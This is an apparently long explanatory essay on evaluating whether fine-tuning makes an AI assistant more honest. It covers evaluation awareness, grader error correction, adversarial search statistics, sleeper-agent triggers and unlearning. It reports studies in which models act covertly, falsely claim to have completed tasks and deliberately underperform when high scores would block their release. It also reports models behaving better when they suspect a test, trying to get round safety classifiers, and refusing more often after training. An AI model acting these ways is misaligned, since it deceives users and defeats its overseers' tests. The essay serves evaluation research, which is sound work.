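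A broader claim needs an estimate of σ_runs from somewhere else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) mostly uses one fine-tuned model per setting, but repeats one setting five times with different samples of documents from the same pool. To keep the estimate cautious, it repeats a setting that had varied unusually widely in earlier work. The paper concludes that a single run is a reasonable guide for that kind of setting, but acknowledges that the check covered only one setting and one model, and used an earlier version of the method.

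Borrowing an estimate in this way requires a larger effect. With one run per arm, a difference would have to be about 8.5 points to be significant if the company knew that σ_runs was 3 points, but about 12 points if it had estimated the 3 points from five runs of a similar experiment.

Companies that train models in stages can sometimes repeat only the stages that need less compute. To check their single-run results, Baines and colleagues repeated the final fine-tuning several times on a model based on Gemma 3 12B, starting each time from the same midtrained model. These repeats measure the variation from fine-tuning but not from midtraining, the stage in which the model trained on the charter documents.

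The company could also repeat only the control run, since it can reuse the control models to judge later interventions. In the invented example, with five control runs and one run with the honesty conversations, a difference of about 9 points would be significant. This assumes that treated runs vary as much as control runs. In the BERT experiment, the treated models seemed to vary less than the untreated ones, but an intervention could also make training less stable, and the company couldn't detect that from one treated run.

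## Did the behaviour change, or only the model's response to being tested?

With a good control run and enough runs and prompts, the company can show that the honesty conversations lowered the false-completion rate in its tests. But the assistant might still make as many false claims as before when customers use it. The fine-tuning may have made it better at recognising tests, or changed its writing style so that the grader misses more of its false claims. A control run can't rule out either explanation, because in both cases the fine-tuning caused the lower score.

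### How recognising tests lowers the measured rate

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The model may state this in its written reasoning or give no outward sign of it. Suppose that the assistant makes false claims in 5 per cent of jobs when it suspects a test and in 20 per cent otherwise. If s is the share of jobs in which it suspects a test, the overall rate is

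rate = s × 5% + (1 − s) × 20%

The assistant makes false claims in 20 per cent of jobs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 5 per cent when it does. Before the fine-tuning, it suspects a test in 10 per cent of the company's test jobs, so the measured rate of false claims is 18.5 per cent. If the fine-tuning raises suspicion to 70 per cent, the measured rate falls to 9.5 per cent, even though the two underlying rates haven't changed. If the assistant suspects a test in 1 per cent of real jobs both before and after the fine-tuning, customers would notice no improvement, because the rate of false claims in those jobs stays at about 19.9 per cent.

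Changes in suspicion can also hide a real improvement. Fine-tuning might halve the rate of the behaviour from 20 to 10 per cent in jobs the model does not suspect are tests, and leave it at 5 per cent in jobs it does suspect. If fine-tuning also lowered the share of suspected jobs from 70 to 10 per cent, the measured rate would be 9.5 per cent both before and after.

Realistic tests reduce the problem by keeping suspicion of being tested low in both arms. OpenAI tried to do this with simulated Codex sessions that another model could hardly distinguish from real ones. But the company still needs to know whether the remaining suspicion differs between its models.

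### Why the company can't just drop the suspicious transcripts

The company could read the assistants' reasoning and compare only the transcripts that don't mention a test. This comparison is biased because the fine-tuning affects which transcripts remain. Suppose half the test jobs strongly tempt the assistant to make a false claim and half tempt it weakly. When it doesn't suspect a test, it makes false claims in 30 per cent of the strongly tempting jobs and 10 per cent of the others. Before the fine-tuning, it suspects a test equally often in both kinds of job, so it makes false claims in 20 per cent of the transcripts that remain.

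After the fine-tuning, the assistant suspects a test in 95 per cent of the strongly tempting jobs and 45 per cent of the weakly tempting ones. Nearly all the unsuspicious transcripts now come from the weakly tempting jobs, and the average rate across all the unsuspicious transcripts is 11.7 per cent. The company would see the rate fall by more than 8 percentage points even though the assistant behaves the same as before when it doesn't suspect a test.

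Unstated suspicion causes a similar error. Suppose that the assistant in the original example mentions its suspicion only half the time. Among the transcripts that don't mention a test, fine-tuning then increases the share in which the assistant suspected one from about 5 to 54 per cent. The false-completion rate across all the transcripts that don't mention a test therefore falls from 19.2 to 11.9 per cent, again without any change in conduct.

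To avoid both errors, the company has to vary suspicion experimentally. It could write two versions of each job, one that looks like ordinary work and one that looks like a test, and give both versions to the control model and the fine-tuned one. If the cues worked perfectly, the results might look like this:

| Model | Looks like real work | Looks like a test |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 5% |
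| Fine-tuned, if it only got better at recognising tests | 20% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned, if it learned to be honest only in tests | 20% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned, if it became more honest in general | 8% | 3% |

Cues that a conversation is real are less reliable. Telling a model that it is talking to a real customer may make it more likely to treat the conversation as a test, and a fine-tuned model may detect a disguised test that the control does not. As with any edited prompt, the company also needs neutral edits of similar length as a placebo.

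A model can reject even an accurate scenario as implausible. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a test that mentioned o4-mini's successor. The model rejected the idea that a model called o4 or o5 could exist and predicted that the next one would be GPT-5, so the testers had to change the whole scenario.

### Training models not to scheme

Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this problem in a September 2025 paper. They wanted to train models not to scheme (covertly pursue misaligned goals). A model could pass their tests either because it had stopped deceiving people or because it had learned to be honest whenever it recognised a test. Hobbhahn's *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025) explains the experiment and gives rounded figures for its main results.

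The team gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles, such as not to lie or take covert actions, and kept responses in which the models behaved well and cited the principles in their reasoning. They then fine-tuned the models on these responses without the principles in the prompt. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the models' actions, to avoid teaching them to write reasoning that would please a grader.

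The training tasks covered one narrow kind of covert action, in which the model could complete its task only by secretly breaking a rule. The right response was to refuse and report the conflict. Training also included almost identical tasks with an honest solution, which kept the model from learning to refuse everything. The team tested the model in 26 different environments, with incentives for actions such as sabotage, deliberate underperformance and misrepresenting facts. One set of environments came from real cases of deception by OpenAI's models.

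After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The rate of these mentions at least doubled for o3 and reached about 5 per cent for both models, even though the team had removed transcripts that mentioned testing from the fine-tuning data.

The increase in stated suspicion is far too small to explain the result. Even if o3 never acted covertly when it mentioned a test, a rise in such mentions from 2 to 5 per cent of cases would have lowered its covert-action rate only from 13 to about 12.6 per cent. For suspicion to explain the whole fall, o3 would have to suspect a test in about 97 per cent of cases, nearly always without saying so, and never act covertly in those cases. Hobbhahn also thinks it very unlikely that evaluation awareness explains the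 whole reduction.

The team edited the models' reasoning to find out whether suspicion of being tested affects behaviour. When they removed passages about being tested and had the model continue, the covert-action rate rose from 13 to 24 per cent. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, it fell from 24 to 18 per cent. (Hobbhahn calls the first pair of figures "eval awareness" in one talk, but in the other he makes clear that covert behaviour rose.) This is stronger evidence of an effect than a correlation between suspicion and good behaviour, because the team changed the reasoning themselves.

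The edits also suggest that suspicion has a limited effect. Inserted suspicion lowered the rate by a quarter, and suspicion the model produced itself lowered it by a little under half. Even if suspicion had lowered o3's original rate by the larger amount in every test, the rate would still be about 7 per cent, far above the 0.4 per cent measured after training. But the training could have strengthened the link between suspicion and honesty. To test this, researchers would need to make the same edits before and after training and compare the effects.

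Editing can also leave some of the model's suspicion in place, because deleting a sentence about a test doesn't necessarily remove what led the model to write it. Hobbhahn gives this as one possible reason the effects were not larger.

### Reasoning about rewards and oversight

Ordinary training can make a model reason more about tests even when nobody intends to change its behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A developer who compared models from before and after this stage could therefore mistake greater evaluation awareness for better behaviour.

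Metagaming, a broader category, is OpenAI's term for reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the scenario the model has been given. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will run on its code is metagaming, regardless of whether it treats the job as real or whether those tests exist. Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and capability, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

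This matters for the honesty claim because a model may report truthfully only when it expects somebody to check. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model gets an impossible coding task and may falsely claim to have completed it. Metagaming appeared in 62.1 per cent of responses at the end of the capability training and in 58.3 per cent when OpenAI released o3. A company that saw such reasoning in its own tests would need to know how its assistant behaves when the assistant doesn't expect to be checked.

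A fall in metagaming is hard to interpret too. In a test where models could falsify safety logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of capability training and release, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. The company is still looking for a way to tell these explanations apart.

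Testers also cannot assume that a model behaves better when it thinks about oversight. In a test where high scores would supposedly stop its release, the share of responses with metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent over the same period, and the share in which the model deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

In real use, such reasoning seems rare. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03 per cent of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures come from different models and miss unstated metagaming, so they can't be used to estimate s reliably, but they suggest that alignment tests can produce far more reasoning about oversight than ordinary use does.

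The problem persists in newer models. According to the news site Transformer, statements about being tested appear much more often in GPT-6 Astra's output than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Astra writes out less of its reasoning. In its revised system card for Astra, OpenAI advises readers to interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

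### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Researchers can also try to change suspicion by steering, which means altering a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair suggested a real user and the other an evaluation. At each layer of the network, they calculated the average difference in activations:

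v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

Here xᵢ⁺ is the real-user prompt in pair i, xᵢ⁻ is the evaluation prompt, and a(x) is the activation at a prompt's last token. Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes moves them towards the real-user side, and subtracting it moves them towards the evaluation side.

In all six open models the team tested, the internal measure at the best layer distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet no model showed signs of evaluation awareness in more than 6.1 per cent of its responses, and the internal measure barely predicted which ones, with correlations below 0.19. Benchmark prompts and real conversations also differ in topic and length, which might partly explain why they could be distinguished, although the matched pairs make this less likely. Even so, a model's silence about being tested shouldn't be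 treated as proof that it hasn't recognised a test.

When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the evaluation side, three of the four models they steered mentioned testing more often. The fourth, Qwen3-32B, gave irregular results and some empty responses. The experiment measured what models wrote about tests, so it doesn't show whether steering changed their behaviour in other ways.

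In their results for Olmo 3, signs of awareness rose after supervised fine-tuning from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent of responses in the smaller model and from 0.9 to 3.4 per cent in the larger one. The direction v also changed considerably at this stage, then stayed almost the same through later training. The honesty company should therefore calculate v separately for its control and fine-tuned models, and check that steering suppresses awareness about equally well in both.

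Anthropic has used steering to test whether its models behave worse when they are less aware of being tested. This was an important question for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic honeypots. Hobbhahn said he could no longer trust the results of Apollo's tests because the model stated that it was being tested in 54 per cent of cases, on the strictest measure. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that misaligned responses sometimes increased when Anthropic suppressed this awareness. At least some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on features related to evaluation awareness.

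Claude Opus 4.5 was not trained on those honeypots, but it mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that steering reduced these mentions with little effect on misbehaviour, and tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on thoughts about testing to decide how to act. The post also recommends steering until the model no longer mentions tests at all. A reply objects that this might only stop the model from mentioning tests, while its unstated recognition of them still affects its behaviour.

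A rise in misbehaviour under steering is ambiguous too. Anthropic found that steering modestly increased Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). It gives two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real situations than the tests suggest. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. It would then do the same with real requests, and steering would have removed a useful safeguard.

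Suppressing Claude Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested again increased its cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to a summary by hugobowne in *Evaluation Awareness*. Even with this awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. If the suppression worked, greater awareness can't fully explain why the newer model misbehaved less. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mention being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, and that the model can largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

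To show that training had an effect, the company has to steer both the fine-tuned model and a comparison model. In the invented results, the false-completion rate was 11 per cent in the placebo arm and 8 per cent in the arm with the honesty conversations. If suppressing awareness of being tested changed these rates to 12 and 11.5 per cent, most of the 3-point effect would have disappeared, which would suggest that it depended on recognising tests. If the rates became 12 and 9 per cent, the effect would have survived.

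The company should also steer both models with random directions of the same size, because any large disturbance could make an assistant worse at reporting its work. If suppressing awareness of being tested changes nothing, the assistant's behaviour may not depend on it, or the steering may have missed the relevant part of the network.

Monitoring real use provides a separate check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions from internal use, the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Such figures describe behaviour outside artificial tests, although a model may suspect monitoring during real work too.

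### When the grader reads one model differently

Even if the assistant never suspects a test, fine-tuning can lower its measured false-completion rate by changing its style. If its claims of completion become vaguer, the grader may miss them, even though they mislead customers just as badly.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme form of this problem. Fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent responses to safety prompts, and automated graders judged these responses unreliably. The apparent effect of fine-tuning on safety could change depending on which grader was used.

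A grader's sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest reports that it passes. If θ is the true false-completion rate, the rate that the grader reports is, on average,

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the grader is also better than chance, its errors make an effect look smaller but can't create one or reverse its direction. Errors that differ between arms can create an apparent effect or reverse the direction of a real one.

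Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The company can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people label a sample of responses. In this invented example, the fine-tuning has no effect on honesty, but the grader catches fewer false claims because of the new style:

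| | Control | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| True false-completion rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rate reported by the grader | 22% | 14% |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected with the control's error rates | 20% | 10.6% |

Without a correction, the rate appears to fall by 8 points. If the company labels only the control model's responses and uses those error rates to correct both arms, the correction makes the comparison worse by increasing the apparent fall to 9.4 points.

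In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions and found that sharing error rates in this way can reverse a result. On the biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's with one grader, and 0.18 and 0.53 with another. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. These models came from different developers, so sharing error rates between two versions of one assistant may be less misleading, but the company can't know this without labelled answers from both versions.

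Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. He warns that a difference consistent with zero is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models. For example, a grader could have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model, and a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 on the other. J would be 0.6 for both, but if the true rate were 20 per cent for both, the grader would report 42 per cent for the first and 22 per cent for the second. The company should therefore also report sensitivity and specificity separately.

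Correcting each arm separately takes many labels. Suppose that, in the example with the new style, the grader scores 1,000 responses per arm, and people label 100 false claims and 100 honest reports from each arm. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the corrected difference is about ±11 points. The interval for the uncorrected difference is narrower, at about ±3.3 points, but it is centred on a fall of 8 points and excludes the true value of zero. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the results to decide whether to label more false claims or more honest reports.

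Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human and model labels. In its simplest form, it takes the rate that people find in a random sample, adds the grader's rate on all responses, and subtracts the grader's rate on that sample. If people find false claims in 21 per cent of the sample, and the grader's rate is 15 per cent on the sample and 14 per cent overall, the estimate is 21 + 14 − 15 = 20 per cent. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method was more reliable with poor graders than the correction from sensitivity and specificity.

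Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it still works when false claims are more common in the labelled sample than in the test, provided the grader's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. The honesty company can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample of each arm's own test responses, because both methods work with such a sample.

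### Using human labels

The people who label the responses should not know which model wrote them, because they may give the new, supposedly honest assistant the benefit of the doubt. The company should shuffle the responses from all the arms, remove model names and dates, and give the labellers the log of what the assistant did. The labellers should then use written rules to decide whether the assistant's report would mislead a customer about that work. The rules should cover vague claims such as "everything should be in order".

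The sample has to include responses that the grader passed. Checking only the flagged ones can remove false alarms, but it can't reveal false claims the grader missed. Such checks can take a lot of work. In the scheming study, Hobbhahn says, about six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every flagged case, and counted only those in which the model clearly intended to act covertly. Because the training also changed how the models reasoned, this rule could have missed more cases after training than before. However, he estimates that counting less strictly would roughly double all the rates, so the large reduction would remain.

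Human labels also contain errors, and these can differ between arms if one assistant writes more persuasively. At least two people should label each response independently, and a third who doesn't know the arm can settle disagreements. The company can also ask labellers to guess which assistant wrote each response. If they guess much better than chance, they are recognising the arms by style, and they could instead label a plain list of each report's claims, once someone else has checked the list against the report.

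## What can adversarial testing show about the claim?

The false-completion rate is an average over many jobs. Even if the grader is reliable and the assistant treats tests like ordinary work, the honesty fine-tuning could lower this rate considerably while the assistant still misreports its work every time in one uncommon situation. In an adversarial evaluation, testers deliberately search for such situations. The conclusions they can draw depend on whether the company claims to have reduced false reports of completion or eliminated them.

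### Rarer or gone

The claim that false completion claims have become rarer concerns an average. With P(x) again the weight of situation x, and pₐ(x) and p∅(x) the probabilities of a false claim with and without the fine-tuning, it is

Σₓ P(x) · pₐ(x) < Σₓ P(x) · p∅(x)

The claim that they have gone is a worst-case claim:

pₐ(x) ≤ ε for every x in X

Here X is the set of situations that the claim covers, and ε is a tolerance close to zero. The weights P(x) are gone, so a situation that comes up once a year matters as much as one that comes up every minute. The company also has to specify X. If X includes users who order the assistant to write "finished" whatever happens, testers can produce false claims at will without learning much about the assistant's honesty.

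Suppose a tester discovers that the assistant often reports passing tests when the test program printed nothing. One confirmed case refutes the claim that the assistant no longer falsely reports completing its work. It hardly affects the claim that false reports are rarer, because a rate of 8 per cent already implies many of them. If the test program prints nothing in one job in 10,000, and the assistant does this in 60 per cent of those jobs, they add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall rate.

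An adversarial search looks for prompts that make the model fail, so the prompts it finds are unrepresentative by design, like a set of prompts that an older model failed. The failure rate on these prompts doesn't estimate how often customers will run into the problem. The worst case matters more than the average when a single failure, such as a false report that a backup has finished, can do serious harm. It also matters more when somebody wants the assistant to fail, because an attacker can keep choosing the situation where it does.

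### When a search finds nothing

If each of n independent attempts has probability p of producing a failure, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if there are no failures in 1,000 attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If those attempts were a random sample of the company's work, and the assistant handles 100,000 jobs a month, the result would still be compatible with about 300 false claims a month. No finite number of attempts without a failure can bring the bound to zero.

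The bound applies only to the inputs the search would produce. If the company's prompt generator never writes a job with a silent test program, a million clean attempts would provide no evidence about those jobs. The attempts also have to be independent. If 1,000 prompts come from 50 outlines, and prompts from the same outline always succeed or fail together, the company has in effect made 50 attempts, and the bound rises to 5.8 per cent. If the grader misses half of all false claims, the bound doubles.

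Many adversarial searches use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones, so the attempts aren't independent. The company can then count each whole search as one attempt. If 20 separate searches with the same budget all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another such search would succeed is about 14 per cent.

Finding no failures in the fine-tuned assistant doesn't show that the fine-tuning helped. If the same search finds none in the control model either, there may have been none for the fine-tuning to remove, or the search may be too weak to find them.

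### Searching both models equally hard

In an invented example, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a failure in the control model and a 1 in 5,000 chance in the fine-tuned one. The chance of finding at least one failure depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Independent attempts | Control model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 86% |

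A tester who made 1,000 attempts on the control model and 10,000 on the fine-tuned one would be more likely to find a failure in the fine-tuned model, even though failures are five times rarer there. With 10,000 attempts on each, the tester would usually find failures in both, and a report that only listed whether each model had failed would hide the improvement. Testers should therefore state in advance how many attempts they will make, make the same number on each model, and record how many they needed to find a failure.

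The budget should cover computing power and staff time as well as the number of attempts. Both searches should start from the same prompts and use the same tools, and the people running them shouldn't know which model they are attacking. A search method that engineers refined on the control model may be better at finding that model's weaknesses. The company can avoid this by developing the method on an unrelated model, or by putting equal effort into adapting it to each of the two models being tested.

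The search only discovers candidates, some of which will be chance failures. To confirm them, the testers describe each kind of situation in words and have someone write fresh prompts to fit the description. They then sample several new responses from both models. The results might look like this:

| Source of the fresh prompts | Control model's failure rate | Fine-tuned model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
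| Weaknesses found in the control model | 45% | 12% |
| Weaknesses found in the fine-tuned model | 20% | 38% |

If the company had searched only the control model, it would have announced an improvement of 33 points, while a critic who had searched only the fine-tuned model would have reported an 18-point rise in the rate. It is fairer to compare each model on the weaknesses found in its own search, 45 per cent against 38, because this estimates how badly each one does after a search of this size. The 7-point difference could easily come from luck in the searches, so the testers should repeat the whole search several times for each model. To support a claim about the fine-tuning procedure, they also need several training runs.

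### Training for beneficial traits

OpenAI has tested a training intervention with both ordinary evaluations and prompts meant to undo its effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour in realistic conversations would improve a model's behaviour elsewhere. They had a language model write the conversations, each based on one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, and one of 12 domains, such as health or law. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the response.

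These conversations made up 5 per cent of the treated model's reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard data made up the rest. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard data. On held-out conversations about seven of the traits, the treated model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406.

The team then ran both models on 53 evaluations that researchers had built independently of the training data, covering areas such as deception, cheating on coding tasks and mental health. The treated model scored higher on 44 of them and averaged 9.1 points higher across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. On the 16 evaluations built from real user data, the treated model did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.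 These 16 results are the study's best evidence that the gains don't depend entirely on evaluation awareness.

Two more trained models make the result more convincing. The first, whose added conversations were all about health, beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.400 against the baseline's 0.136. The second trained on the original conversations from all the domains, but was rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The rewards, and not just the conversations, therefore seem to have caused the gains.

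Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The treated model refused 23.9 per cent of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7 and 1.5 per cent respectively. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases in which neither model refused. The treated model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 measured traits it had been trained on, and without them the average gain is 0.061. On a test of scheming, the gain was only 0.002. Excluding refusals also has the same weakness as discarding transcripts in which a model suspects a test, because training changes which prompts a model refuses.

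For the adversarial test, the team put a short description of a persona before each conversation. Two personas pushed the model towards harmful answers and one towards careful ones. The table gives average scores on five evaluations of health and mental health:

| Persona | Baseline | Treated model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Gives bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Gives disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
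| Gives careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 points and the treated model's by 0.119, a difference of 0.132 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). The careful persona serves as a control, because a model that ignored all personas would also resist the harmful ones. The careful persona raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the treated model had become harder to steer towards harmful behaviour without becoming harder to steer in general.

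This supports a claim about average resistance to two harmful personas, but not a worst-case claim, because both models received the same fixed prompts and the study describes no search for the prompts that would lower each model's score the most. Even with these prompts, the bad medical persona lowered the treated model's score by about a quarter. The error bars in the main comparisons cover variation between test samples but not between training runs. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiment with OpenAI's models and internal tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues call for stronger prompt attacks and more varied models.

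### Behaviour that training only hides

Training can seem to remove a behaviour that still appears when a particular trigger is present. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) described this problem in deceptive models whose behaviour persisted through safety training. If the trigger is a phrase that ordinary prompts almost never contain, thousands of attempts that don't elicit the behaviour provide almost no evidence that it has gone.

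Researchers who planted the behaviour know its trigger and can test for it directly. A company looking for an unknown trigger can't, but it can measure how good its search is. It could train 20 copies of the assistant, each with a different planted trigger, and give them to searchers who don't know the triggers. If the searchers find only 6 of the 20 within the budget, then finding no trigger in the real assistant is weak evidence that it has none. Even a high success rate would apply only to triggers like the planted ones.

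The same problem arises with unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. A model that no longer gives the right answer may have lost the fact, or may only have stopped stating it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether supposedly unlearned facts could be recovered. A tester can divide the removed facts into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other, then fine-tune the model on one group and ask about the other. If the model can now answer those questions, the unlearning probably hid the facts without erasing them. The tester should give the same fine-tuning to a model that never learned the facts, to check that the improvement isn't just better guessing.

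Fine-tuning can also test whether good behaviour lasts. In OpenAI's study, the researchers fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, using the same data and computing power for each. One had received the reinforcement learning for beneficial traits. The other had received no reinforcement learning at all. Their scores fell by these amounts:

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained for beneficial traits |
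|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other areas in the model trained for beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't show the traits were responsible, because a long period of any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. They could have distinguished the two explanations by also fine-tuning the baseline from their main experiment, which had received the same amount of standard reinforcement learning.

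### Finding side effects nobody predicted

An adversarial search starts with a behaviour that somebody already suspects. The honesty fine-tuning might also have changed behaviours that nobody thought to test, such as how often the assistant gives up on a difficult task. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automated method for finding such changes.

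The method groups prompts by topic and gives the same prompts to the original and modified models. In each group, it sets some prompts aside for validation. GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model to the remaining prompts and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model then reads the hypothesis and responses to the validation prompts, without being told which model wrote each response. It scores how well each response fits the hypothesis's description of the original model. If the hypothesis is useful, the original model's responses should tend to score higher.

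Testing many hypotheses produces false positives. If 135 hypotheses were all useless, about seven would still pass a test at the 5 per cent level. Pope and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The procedure sorts the p-values of all M hypotheses from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

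p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/M) · q

It then accepts the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. Pope and colleagues tested 135 hypotheses with q set to 0.05. If only one hypothesis passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the largest of their p-values can be as high as about 0.015. The procedure controls errors across the whole list, so it doesn't make any particular entry 95 per cent certain.

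To check that the method can find real differences, the team instructed copies of a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a supporter of gun rights. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis identified the persona, even though the team left out the prompts about the persona itself. On average, hypotheses from 65 per cent of the prompt groups identified it, but the figure was 10 per cent for the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing that view.

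The team then examined three real interventions. The first trained a Llama model on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the second edited ten facts in a Llama model's parameters, and the third tried to make a Llama model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many hypotheses passed, averaged over three runs:

| Prompts | Training on reasoning | Editing ten facts | Unlearning Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
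| Statements about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | 108 | 41 | 0 |
| Sentences to complete (50) | 25.3 | 37.3 | 10 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions (15) | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

The fact-editing results show why an open-ended search is worthwhile. The edited model often drifted into unrelated material about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had made Tirana, Albania's capital, the answer to a question, so that edit probably affected more than its target. A standard yes-or-no questionnaire had found almost no change in this model.

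After the Harry Potter unlearning, the model more often left sentences incomplete or filled them with false information. These changes were mild. For the accepted hypotheses about sentence completion, the original model's response outscored the modified model's 59 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the judging model could not detect a difference. The experiment measured only side effects, so it provides no evidence about whether the model had really forgotten Harry Potter.

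Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare or adversarial failures because it examines typical responses. Suppose a modified model does something harmful in 1 per cent of its responses and the original never does. Even a judge that recognised every case would rank the original model's response higher only 50.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In the unlearning experiment, the judge read 200 responses from each model for each hypothesis, so it would have seen about two harmful ones. The method could therefore report no side effects even if the modified model had a rare but dangerous behaviour.

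Parts of an accepted hypothesis may also be wrong. The honesty company should test them the same way as its main claim, by comparing its full-dose arm with its placebo arm and repeating the comparison with other training runs.

### Testing what causes a failure

When a search finds a failure, testers need to know which feature of the prompt caused it. Otherwise, they might leave that feature out of their new prompts and wrongly conclude that the failure was a fluke. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that edits prompts to test whether a suspected feature caused the behaviour.

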